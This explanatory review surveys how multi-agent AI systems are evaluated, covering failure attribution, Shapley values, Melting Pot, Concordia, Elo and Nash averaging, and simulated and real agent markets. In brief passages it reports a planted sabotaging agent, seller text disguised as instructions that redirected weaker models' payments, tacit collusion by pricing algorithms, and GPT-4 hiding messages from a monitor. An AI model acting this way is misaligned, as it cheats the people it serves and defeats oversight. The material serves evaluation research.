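Some failed runs contain no step that makes success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs in which a single agent served airline or retail customers. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still achieve the goal. Only 66 runs (11 percent) had a step that made the goal unachievable. In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, for example by handing the customer to a human. For another agent on telephone-support tasks, 87 percent of failed runs had such a step, so the share depends heavily on the agent and the task. Nobody has measured this share for teams of agents in the same way.

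For runs without such a step, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. On three of their sets of runs, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was therefore right 67 to 96 percent of the time. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. On Magentic-One's logs in Who&When, always naming the last step is right 12 percent of the time, more often than any of the three basic methods that Zhang and colleagues tried with GPT-4o.

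A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, gets its labels from interventions. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators inserted an error into successful runs and kept only those in which the team then failed, producing 12,326 failures with a known cause. Evaluators have to remove information about how the runs were made, as *BLADE* (2026) does, because it can reveal where the error is. In every run kept, one inserted error was enough to change the outcome, which may not be true of natural failures.

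### When several agents share a failure

Suppose the coder writes a bug and the reviewer approves it. Correcting either agent's error would have prevented the crash, so both errors are decisive. Who&When attributes the failure to the coder because the coder's error came first. A reviewer that never catches anything would never be blamed in runs of this kind, even if replacing it were the best fix.

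Suppose the planner leaves out a required feature and the coder breaks a different one. Either error alone would fail the test. Correcting only one error leaves the other, so the test would still fail. Neither error is therefore decisive, and under the definition no agent is responsible for the failure.

Runs with several errors are common. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81 percent of the 143 traces in TRAIL, a dataset of annotated agent traces, contain more than one error. Most attribution methods nevertheless assume a single cause, according to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that accepts several defensible answers and assesses the reasoning behind them. This is fairer to the judge, but it doesn't determine how much each agent contributed to the failure.

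### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's result among its members in 1953. To apply it to a team of agents, evaluators can replace members with experts, one after another, and record how much each replacement raises the success rate. An agent's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

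Here n is the number of agents, |S| is the size of group S, and v(S) is the success rate when experts replace the agents in S. The sum runs over all groups that don't contain agent *i*.

Suppose experiments with the planner, coder and reviewer give these results:

| Agents replaced by experts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Planner | 50% |
| Coder | 60% |
| Reviewer | 60% |
| Coder and reviewer | 60% |
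| Planner and coder | 85% |
| Planner and reviewer | 85% |
| All three | 85% |

An expert coder writes no bugs and an expert reviewer catches every bug, so having both is no better than having one. The three roles can be ordered in six ways. The planner contributes 10 points in the two orders where it comes first and 25 in the other four, for an average of 20. The coder contributes 35 points in the order planner, coder, reviewer, 20 in each of the two orders where it comes first, and nothing in the three where it comes after the reviewer. Its average is 12.5, and so is the reviewer's. The three averages add up to the full gain of 45 points.

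A developer who can make only one repair should still choose the coder or the reviewer, because replacing either one alone gains 20 points, while replacing the planner alone gains 10. The planner has the highest Shapley value because replacing it gains more once someone has dealt with the bugs. The Shapley value is a poor guide to the first repair because it is a fair division of the whole gain.

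It also handles the case where the planner and the coder make independent errors. The task succeeds only if both errors are corrected, so each agent gets half the blame.

The main drawback is cost. Each agent is either replaced or not, so n agents form 2ⁿ groups. Five agents form 32 groups, and ten form 1,024. At a success rate of 50 percent, it takes 100 runs to measure one group's rate with a standard error of 5 points. Five agents would therefore need 3,200 runs, or about $5,900 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run. Evaluators can save money by testing a random sample of orders, but the results are then less certain. They also have to decide what replaces an agent, because a human expert, a stronger model and a simple program would give different values.

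### Blame depends on what an agent could have known

Contributing to a failure is different from being to blame for it. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, begin with the blame of a group. It depends on how much less likely the group could have made the bad outcome by acting differently, with a reduction if acting differently would have been costly. For a given alternative, in simplified form,

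blame = drop in probability × (N − extra cost) / N

where N controls how much costs matter. Suppose thorough testing by the coder and reviewer would have lowered the chance of a crash from 50 to 10 percent, at an extra cost of 20 units. If N is 100, their joint blame is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members.

This account differs from a replay because its probabilities describe what one could have believed before the outcome. Suppose the coder follows a library's official documentation, which is wrong. Replays would show that the coder's step caused the crash, but the coder had no reason to expect a crash, so its blame would be close to zero. The calculation can use either the beliefs an agent had or the beliefs it should have had. For liability, what the agent or its operator should have known seems more relevant.

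Applying this to language models is hard because someone has to supply the probabilities and costs. A log may show that an agent received a warning, but not how likely the agent thought a crash was. The account is more useful for making people state their assumptions about foresight and cost than for producing an exact percentage.

### What the traces leave out

Many logs record what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Who&When's annotators sometimes had to visit websites to find out whether information was missing or the agent had overlooked it, and this check becomes unreliable once a page changes. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark with fuller traces. Agents that browse the web, edit code or do other concrete work were responsible for more than half of the failures in this benchmark. Mistakes in dividing up the task often became visible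 only later, so a search that starts from the visible problem has to go far back in the trace.

An agent's text may also look normal when its behaviour is not, because a log may not show whether a weak argument is sabotage. In the share-trading test, one planted fault was a researcher agent that was supposed to argue for an investment but quietly undermined the case. POIROT's full procedure, in which the agents also questioned one another, identified it in only 3 of 51 sessions.

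Some evidence of failure appears only in a model's internal activations. Naagarajan and Streif recorded these activations in a small Llama model and measured how far they were from those in successful runs. This score ranked a failed run above a successful one 79 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a similar score based on the text. The activation score is still too imprecise to replace human review. If 1 percent of runs fail and the threshold flags a tenth of the successful ones, only 6 percent of the flagged runs would be failures.

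Failures are also harder to trace when agents belong to different companies, because each may keep its own context private. MAST is based on teams that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes failures that MAST doesn't cover, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs. The log of such a run contains no wrong message, and an investigator may need records from several companies to establish that any agent could have helped.

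## Melting Pot and the Concordia contest: scoring an agent that depends on others

In the stag hunt, a game from game theory, two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 2 points, and a player can catch one alone. A stag is worth 4 points to each player if both hunt it, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. An agent that always hunts stags averages 3.6 points when 90 percent of the players it meets do the same, and 0.4 points when only 10 percent do. An agent that always hunts hares averages 2 points either way. Which agent is better therefore depends on their co-players, the other agents they meet.

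Developers often test an agent against copies of itself, which is called self-play. This measures how well the agent performs in one group, which may be unlike any group it encounters after release.

### Melting Pot

DeepMind's Melting Pot tests agents among co-players they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to drive well in both cases.

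The agents in Melting Pot were small neural networks that learned simple video games by trial and error, not language models. Developers train a group of agents on a game for as long as they like. Evaluators then put some of these agents into the same game with unfamiliar bots, and the agents can't train any further. The score is the average payoff of the tested agents:

score = (1/m) × Σ Rᵢ

Here m is the number of tested agents and Rᵢ is the expected payoff of agent *i*. The bots' payoffs don't count. Bots are the majority in "visitor" scenarios and the minority in "resident" scenarios. In another kind of scenario, every player is a copy of the same agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved like it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes the successor, stresses that the agents already know the game, so the test isolates how they cope with strangers.

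In the game Clean Up, seven players collect apples worth 1 point each. A nearby river constantly gets dirtier, and apples stop growing if it gets too dirty. Cleaning the river benefits everyone, but a player has to leave the orchard to do it. The table shows the average points per tested agent for two learning algorithms. OPRE rewarded each agent for its own apples, while the "prosocial" version of V-MPO rewarded each agent for the group's average.

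| Co-players | OPRE | Prosocial V-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| The agents it trained with | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Four bots that clean and rarely eat | 330.6 | 354.5 |
| Four bots that take turns, cleaning first | 181.3 | 185.1 |
| Three bots that eat and never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Six copies of the same agent | 0.0 | 13.5 |

OPRE's agents probably never learned to clean. They get few or no apples when they play only with each other, but 331 each when they play with bots that do the cleaning. An evaluator who saw only the second result might think they cooperate well. They weren't especially good free riders either, since an agent trained directly with the cleaning bots got 723.

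The prosocial agents did well with the agents they had trained with, but badly when copies of one agent filled all seven places. They had probably divided the work, with some cleaning and others eating, and a group of only cleaners or only eaters gets few apples.

Melting Pot has 21 games and about 85 scenarios. Across all of them, agents with a prosocial reward did worse on average than selfish ones, although they often did better in self-play. In a game where players have to agree on one of two composers, prosocial OPRE agents scored 10.6 in self-play and ordinary OPRE agents scored 10.4. When they visited a population that always chose Bach, the prosocial agents scored 1.6 and the ordinary ones scored 8.9.

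### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that applied the same method to language model agents at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. In Concordia, agents describe their intended actions in words, and another language model, the Game Master, determines what happens.

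The contest used five situations. Merchants haggle over fruit, and friends with different favourite pubs try to spend the evening together. Workers decide whether to join a strike that succeeds only if enough of them take part. The elders of two villages negotiate a defence against raiders. Contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and can talk between rounds.

Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the entrants wrote only the harness. This kept richer teams from winning by using a better model. For two months, entrants could test their agents on public scenarios. The 25 final entries then faced 14 held-out scenarios with new times, places and numbers of players. The co-players were also new and followed patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness or cooperating only with those who cooperate.

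The average score was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the lowest theoretically possible result in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five entries clearly beat a baseline called the "rational agent". Several entrants reported their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, which suggests these entrants had fitted their harnesses to those scenarios. The held-out scenarios may also have been harder, so the drop doesn't measure overfitting exactly.

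The designers had labelled each scenario in advance with the skills it should require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. We can't easily tell which skill lowered the scores, because the 14 scenarios came from only five situations and the labels overlap. The strike and the reality show, for example, both require persuasion and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

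Smith and colleagues also had a language model summarise how agents behaved. In one haggling session, the seller said it had paid two coins for each apple, then offered them at one and a half and later at one and a quarter, so it was losing money unless the two-coin figure was a bluff. The summary still praised the seller's flexibility and called the result a pragmatic agreement.

A stronger model isn't necessarily better at working with unfamiliar agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent delegate 50 arithmetic questions to two agents it didn't know, one right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one of the two within a few rounds, often the worse one, and stayed with it. The more serious problem is that they hardly tested the alternative. Choosing the worse one is a minor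 mistake, because even an agent that tried each of them 25 times would see the worse one do at least as well in about 28 percent of runs. A score can also depend on which co-player an agent happens to try first, so an evaluator can learn little from one run.

### Two thousand groups of five

Suppose evaluators have ten kinds of agent and want to test every possible group of five. A group can contain several agents of the same kind, so the number of groups is

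14! / (5! × 9!) = 2,002

An eleventh kind adds another 1,001 groups, and twenty kinds form 42,504. If the five places have different roles, such as buyer and seller, ten kinds can fill them in 100,000 ways. Running each of the 2,002 groups ten times would cost about $184,000 at $1.84 per agent per run, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average. Choosing items by difficulty, as adaptive tests do, is also harder here, because a co-player's difficulty depends on who else is in the group.

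Melting Pot's design greatly reduces the number of groups to test. Suppose evaluators want to test a new agent against ten kinds of bot in groups of five. For each kind, they could run one copy of the agent with four bots, and four copies with one bot. They could also run one group of five copies. That makes 21 groups instead of 1,001. They would learn how the agent deals with free riders and altruists separately, but not how it deals with both at once.

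A random sample of groups includes mixtures but can miss rare ones. Out of 100 groups drawn from the 2,002, about 11 would contain any given pair of kinds. If a failure occurs only when three particular kinds meet, there is a 6 percent chance that none of the 100 groups contains all three. If the failure requires five particular kinds, the chance of missing it is 95 percent. Some behaviour appears only in populations much larger than five.

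Evaluators also have to decide which kinds of bots to include. Bots that follow a known strategy make results easy to interpret, but designers have to think of the strategy and be able to build it. In one Melting Pot game, two players have to trust each other to guard the two entrances to a room of apples, which the learning algorithms of the time rarely managed. Leibo and colleagues solved this by penalising bots during training for crossing the middle of the room. Each bot then guarded its own side, which made it a reliable partner even though it hadn't learned anything about trust.

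Other contestants' agents are more varied, and the Concordia contest used them in its final round. But an agent's score then depends on who else entered, so it can change when a new competitor arrives. Neither method gives a representative sample of the agents that will be in use a year from now.

### Elo ratings and the extra pair of scissors

Even with complete results, evaluators still have to turn them into a ranking. Chess federations and many AI leaderboards use Elo ratings. The predicted probability that player *i* beats player *j* depends on the difference between their ratings:

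p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (result − p), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. So an unexpected win raises the rating more than an expected one. If all players keep playing each other equally often, the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins matches the actual number.

Suppose three agents play rock, paper and scissors, and each wins 99 percent of the games it should win. Each wins half its games overall, so all three have the same Elo rating, and Elo predicts a 50 percent chance of winning for every match. Now someone enters a copy of scissors. Rock now beats two of its three opponents and rises to first place, although no agent has changed its strategy. With an average rating of 1500, rock settles at about 1590, both scissors at 1500 and paper at 1410. These ratings imply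 that rock beats paper 74 percent of the time, but it wins only 1 percent of their games.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo is essentially an average over all opponents. Elo therefore ignores cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a developer can raise an agent's rating by entering many copies of an opponent it beats.

Cycles also occur in serious competition. In Go, version A of AlphaGo beat version B in 70 percent of games, B always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat A in 60 percent of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues' extension of Elo, which gives each player extra numbers to represent cycles, predicted all three winners correctly. Its ratings can still change when someone adds copies of a player.

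### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. It starts from the log-odds of winning each match, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 4.6 for a 99 percent chance of winning and −4.6 for a 1 percent chance. Two imaginary captains each choose a mix of agents, draw one at random from it and let the two agents play. At a Nash equilibrium, neither captain can do better by changing their own mix.

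Suppose a captain gives each of the four agents a quarter of the weight. Half of the draws are then scissors, and the other captain can choose rock every time and average +1.15. If the two scissors together get only a third of the weight, rock's average is

⅓ × (−4.6) + ⅙ × 4.6 + ⅙ × 4.6 + ⅓ × 0 = 0

where the terms are its matches against paper, the two scissors and itself. Paper and scissors also average 0, so the other captain has no way to gain. Any division of that third between the two scissors would work. Nash averaging chooses the most even mix, so there is only one answer. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against this mix.

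| Agent | Plain average of log-odds | Elo rating | Weight in the Nash mix | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | +1.15 | 1590 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Paper | −1.15 | 1410 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Each scissors | 0 | 1500 | 1/6 | 0 |

A hundred copies of scissors would share the same third, and all the ratings would still be 0. This also makes the method useful for choosing test opponents. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used it to select a fixed set of evaluation teams from ten candidates.

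Nash averaging can give many agents the same rating and give most opponents or tasks no weight. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players on 54 Atari games, the human player tied with the best AI agents. They concluded that the usual average had favoured AI agents because too many of the games suited them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available.

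Ratings can also change abruptly. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three agents in a rock-paper-scissors cycle gradually become more unequal in strength. Their ratings stay tied at 0 until one agent no longer loses to either of the others. That agent then receives all the weight, and the rating of the agent it beats drops immediately from 0 to −1.5. A small measurement error near that point could change the whole ranking.

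A more basic objection is that copies should sometimes count. If half the sellers in a market play scissors, a company that wants to trade there should choose rock, which the plain average correctly ranks first. Nash averaging instead measures how an agent does against the mix of opponents that is hardest to beat. An evaluator who knows how common each kind of co-player is should weight the results by those frequencies.

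The method also assumes two players with opposite interests. Clean Up has seven players who could all gain from cleaning, so it may have several equilibria that give different ratings, and finding one can take too much computation. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that an earlier extension to games with many players doesn't guarantee that copies have no effect on the ratings, and offers a method that does.

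### α-Rank and voting

α-Rank, from 2019, handles many players and mixed interests by borrowing from evolution. It imagines a population that all uses one strategy until a newcomer with another strategy appears. A newcomer that does better tends to take over, and a strategy's rank is the share of time it dominates in the long run. This doesn't remove the effect of copies. In a simple version where all newcomers are equally likely and the winner always takes over, the second scissors gives paper more rivals that can displace it. Rock then dominates 40 percent of the time, and paper and each scissors 20 percent.

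Voting methods treat each scenario as a voter who ranks the agents, which avoids comparing points from haggling with points from a strike. An agent that beats each rival in a majority of scenarios is a Condorcet winner. There is no such winner when the top agents beat one another in a cycle, and voting rules handle that case differently. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) describes the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that best fits the voters' preferences between pairs of agents. Copeland's method counts how many rivals each agent beats, and ranked pairs accepts the clearest majorities first and skips any that would create a cycle. Because these methods use only the order of the agents in each scenario, an agent that wins narrowly in eight scenarios and fails disastrously in six can still come first.

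The Concordia contest shows how much agents' rankings can depend on the choice of co-players and ranking method. Smith and colleagues ranked the entries by Elo on the held-out scenarios, then had the top five and the baseline play one another. The table shows their places.

| Entry | Held-out scenarios, Elo | Held-out scenarios, Copeland | Held-out scenarios, ranked pairs | Final, Elo | Final, voting |
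|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 | 5 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 | 4 |

Megamind ranked first on the held-out scenarios by every method in the table, but ranked last by Elo when it played against the other finalists, below even the baseline. The three voting rules that Smith and colleagues used in the final placed it fourth. Its early lead over taehun_cgcal, the eventual winner, was only 24 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 53 percent of comparisons, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Taehun_cgcal's harness searched for common ground with the other agents while considering its own expected profit.

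### Copied prompts on a language model leaderboard

The problem with copies also affects leaderboards where language models don't interact with each other. Users write the prompts on Chatbot Arena, and if many of them ask similar questions, models that are good at those questions rank higher.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats such a leaderboard as a three-player game. The "king" chooses a model and tries to win the comparison. The "rebel" chooses a model to beat the king's and is penalized for picking the same one. The third player chooses a prompt and gains when the prompt separates the two models' answers. A model's rating is how well the king would do by choosing it when the other two players make their equilibrium choices.

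The researchers used 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. It gave eight verdicts on each prompt for each of the 136 pairs of models, or 544,000 in total. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. By 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen sharply, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500.

The experiment shows that the method resists copied prompts, but not that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model. Gemini was judging its own answers, and computing an equilibrium can't correct for a judge's bias. The method fully protects the ranking only against exact copies. With near copies, the ranking degraded gradually. The ratings also depended largely on a small set of prompts on which strong models differ, so a mistaken verdict on one of them matters more than it would in a plain average.

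### Whose payoff counts

In Melting Pot's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both try to exploit each other, they get 1 each. An agent that exploits a cooperator therefore gets 1 point more than it would by cooperating, while the other player gets 3 fewer.

One scenario puts a single agent among seven bots that nearly always cooperate, and its designers state that a rational agent should exploit them. Of the agents trained with the algorithm A3C, the selfish version averaged 30.9 points there and the prosocial version averaged 5.7. The ranking reversed when copies of one agent filled all eight places, with the selfish version averaging 7.1 and the prosocial version 19.1.

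Leibo and colleagues recommend also measuring how well the bots do. On average, the bots earned more when they played with prosocial agents, and their payoffs usually stayed about as equal as before. In "chicken", a game where mutual aggression is the worst outcome, prosocial agents made the bots much better off but slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a prosocial agent to exploit.

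Smith and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by choosing situations where an agent does well mainly by finding gains for everyone. An individual score is a reasonable measure of cooperation only in such situations. Some entries had strategies that would worry a co-player. The designers of peace_agent described its approach as manipulating opponents' reasoning. Secret AIgent tried to recognise copies of itself and cooperate with them, which can help in a scenario where most players are copies but is little evidence of how it treats strangers. It came 20th of 26 by Elo, counting the baseline.

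Adding up everyone's payoffs has the opposite weakness. Suppose an apple cost the seller 1 coin and is worth 3 to the buyer. Any price in between produces a total gain of 2 coins, so the total doesn't show whether the seller's agent got a fair price or settled for 1.10. Adding payoffs also assumes that a coin matters equally to both sides.

Evaluators can avoid these problems by reporting the agent's own payoff and its co-players' payoffs separately. They can compare the co-players' payoffs with what the same co-players earn when a reference agent replaces the tested agent. A trader choosing an agent may look mainly at the agent's own payoff, but whoever runs the market also needs to know the co-players' payoffs.

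## Magentic Marketplace and deployed agents: behaviour that appears only in groups

Testing an agent against a few kinds of co-player doesn't show evaluators what will happen when hundreds of agents trade in one market. An agent that compares three price quotes correctly in a test may do worse in a market, where offers arrive one at a time and some sellers lie. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, for measuring such effects.

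### A simulated market with a known best result

In Magentic Marketplace, every customer and every business has its own agent. Each customer wants one to three dishes from a Mexican restaurant and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a directory, exchanges messages with the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays. At first, it doesn't know which restaurants meet the request or what they charge, and the restaurants don't know the customer's budget. A second version replaces the restaurants with contractors. The markets have either 33 invented customers and 99 invented businesses or 100 and 300. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

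A customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes every dish and amenity and 0 if anything is missing. V is twice the average price of the dishes. Suppose the dishes cost $11 on average, so V is $22. A customer who gets everything for $9 gains $13, and one who pays $11 gains $11. A customer who pays $8 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating loses $8. Consumer welfare is the sum over all customers. It leaves out the businesses, for which a lower price is a loss.

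Because the researchers know every menu and price, they can calculate the best possible result, in which each customer buys from the cheapest business that meets the whole request. They also calculated what simple rules would achieve, such as buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking the amenities. With an ordinary word search, leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than this rule. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Those two could therefore handle the conversation and the purchase, and they lost most of their welfare because they had trouble finding the right businesses. All the models are now more than a year old.

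### First offers, more choice and false claims

Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60 to 100 percent of cases and hardly ever accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, although for GPT-4.1 with contractors it was only 4.5-fold (60 percent against 13.3 percent). The order of the search results mattered much less. When three businesses differed only in their place on the list, the frontier models chose each about equally often.

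Taking the first acceptable offer hurts the customer only when a later offer is better. But if most customers' agents do it, a restaurant gains more by answering a second sooner than by cutting its price by $2. Bansal and colleagues expect a race for speed, but their experiment couldn't show one because the simulated businesses don't learn from past sales. A test with one customer and three businesses can detect the bias toward first offers, but measuring its effect on prices would require a whole market of businesses that adapt.

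When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, lost the least, so general ability did not predict the losses well here, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to have more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which makes them more likely to receive a poor offer early and accept it.

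In another experiment, some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the strongest false instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. False instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

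### Agents that traded real belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold employees' possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods, including a snowboard identical to one the recipient already owned.

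People supplied the goods, the asking prices and any instructions on how to negotiate, and the agents did the rest. Items from sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference came from the higher asking prices those sellers had set, and the instruction itself had no significant effect.

Anthropic also ran three parallel copies of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and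 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed Haiku's disadvantage, which was measurable because the same goods sold in several markets.

The participants were volunteers and colleagues, all the agents were versions of Claude, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. Prices could be quite different among strangers, some of whom used agents designed to exploit others.

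A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had employees in six offices give away books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

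### Two million accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, is a much larger group that no researcher set up as an experiment. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top 10 percent of agents receive nearly half of all incoming interactions. Interaction volume grows with network size much as it does among people, but in other respects Moltbook is at or beyond the extremes of the human networks it was compared with.

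These patterns don't show that the agents socialise. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that even the "small-world" structure typical of human networks, in which a few links connect almost any two members, can arise without social behaviour. It suggests that the agents may be superficially imitating human exchange, or socialising in ways unlike ours.

It is also unclear how much of the activity came from people. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes a site with no human users in the loop, but *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz whose title calls Moltbook a network "any human can control". A post about agents rebelling would look the same whether it came from an agent left to itself, an agent whose owner asked for it, or a person using an agent's account.

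Researchers also had no control over which agents met. If two agents that often reply to each other write alike, one may have influenced the other, or they may have been alike from the start because they run on the same model. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites a work whose title states that observational studies of social networks generally confound influence with existing similarity. An experimenter could separate the two by assigning agents to conversations at random.

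### How a group can fail when every member passes

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They describe several ways agents that work well separately can fail together.

One cause of behaviour that appears only in groups is feedback, in which each agent's output becomes another's input. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking about $24 million for a biology textbook. Suppose one seller always charges 99.8 percent of its rival's price and the other always charges 127 percent. Against a rival with a fixed price, either rule gives a stable and sensible price, so each would pass a test on its own. Together they multiply the price by 0.998 × 1.27, or about 1.27, in every round, so a $100 book costs more than $1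 million after 39 rounds.

Language models can also drive each other towards a bad result. Piatti and colleagues tested how well 15 models share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. Hammond and colleagues explain that when one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more.

Using copies of one model adds the risk of correlated errors. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same agent, which fails at each shop on 1 percent of days. The average is ten failures a day whether or not the shops fail together. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and a day with 50 failures practically never happens. Correlated failures increase the spread, just as grouped questions increase a benchmark's standard error. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two shops, the standard deviation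 is about 32, and days with 50 failures are no longer surprising. In the extreme case, all 1,000 shops fail together on one day in a hundred. Testing a single agent would show the same 1 percent failure rate in all these cases.

Hammond and colleagues base their argument for this risk on the small number of leading models and the overlap in their training data, not on a direct experiment. The closest evidence from Magentic Marketplace is that a single false instruction could capture every payment. A direct test would run the same market twice, once with all customers using one model and once with customers using a mixture of equally capable models, and compare how often many customers fail at once.

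Tacit collusion is cooperation between competitors without any agreement or message. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €100 a day if both keep their prices high and €60 if both charge less. A station that undercuts the other earns €150 on the first day, but then the rival matches its price and both earn €60 a day. Undercutting therefore earns more than keeping the price high over two days (€210 against €200), but less over three (€270 against €300). An algorithm that learns from its profits can end up keeping prices high, so drivers pay more. An evaluator who tested it against a station with a fixed high price would see it undercut and might conclude that it competes.

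Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021) found that independent learning algorithms can learn to collude in simple simulated markets. Evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28 percent where two stations competed, and by 9 percent across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence of collusion. But the stations chose whether to adopt an algorithm, and an algorithm might also raise margins by predicting demand better, so this evidence is less clear-cut than the simulations. Reading agents' messages would not settle whether they are colluding, because agents can collude tacitly without sending any, and they can also hide messages from a monitor. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 got hidden messages past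 an equally capable monitor 26 percent of the time.

A group can also fail because no member has all the information. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, each time working from the previous version. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each step lost about 6 percent of the remaining correct answers, which might seem acceptable in a test of one rewrite. A later rewriter can't restore a missing fact because it never sees the original. Some of the loss may come from the styles, since a humorous version for teenagers can reasonably leave things out.

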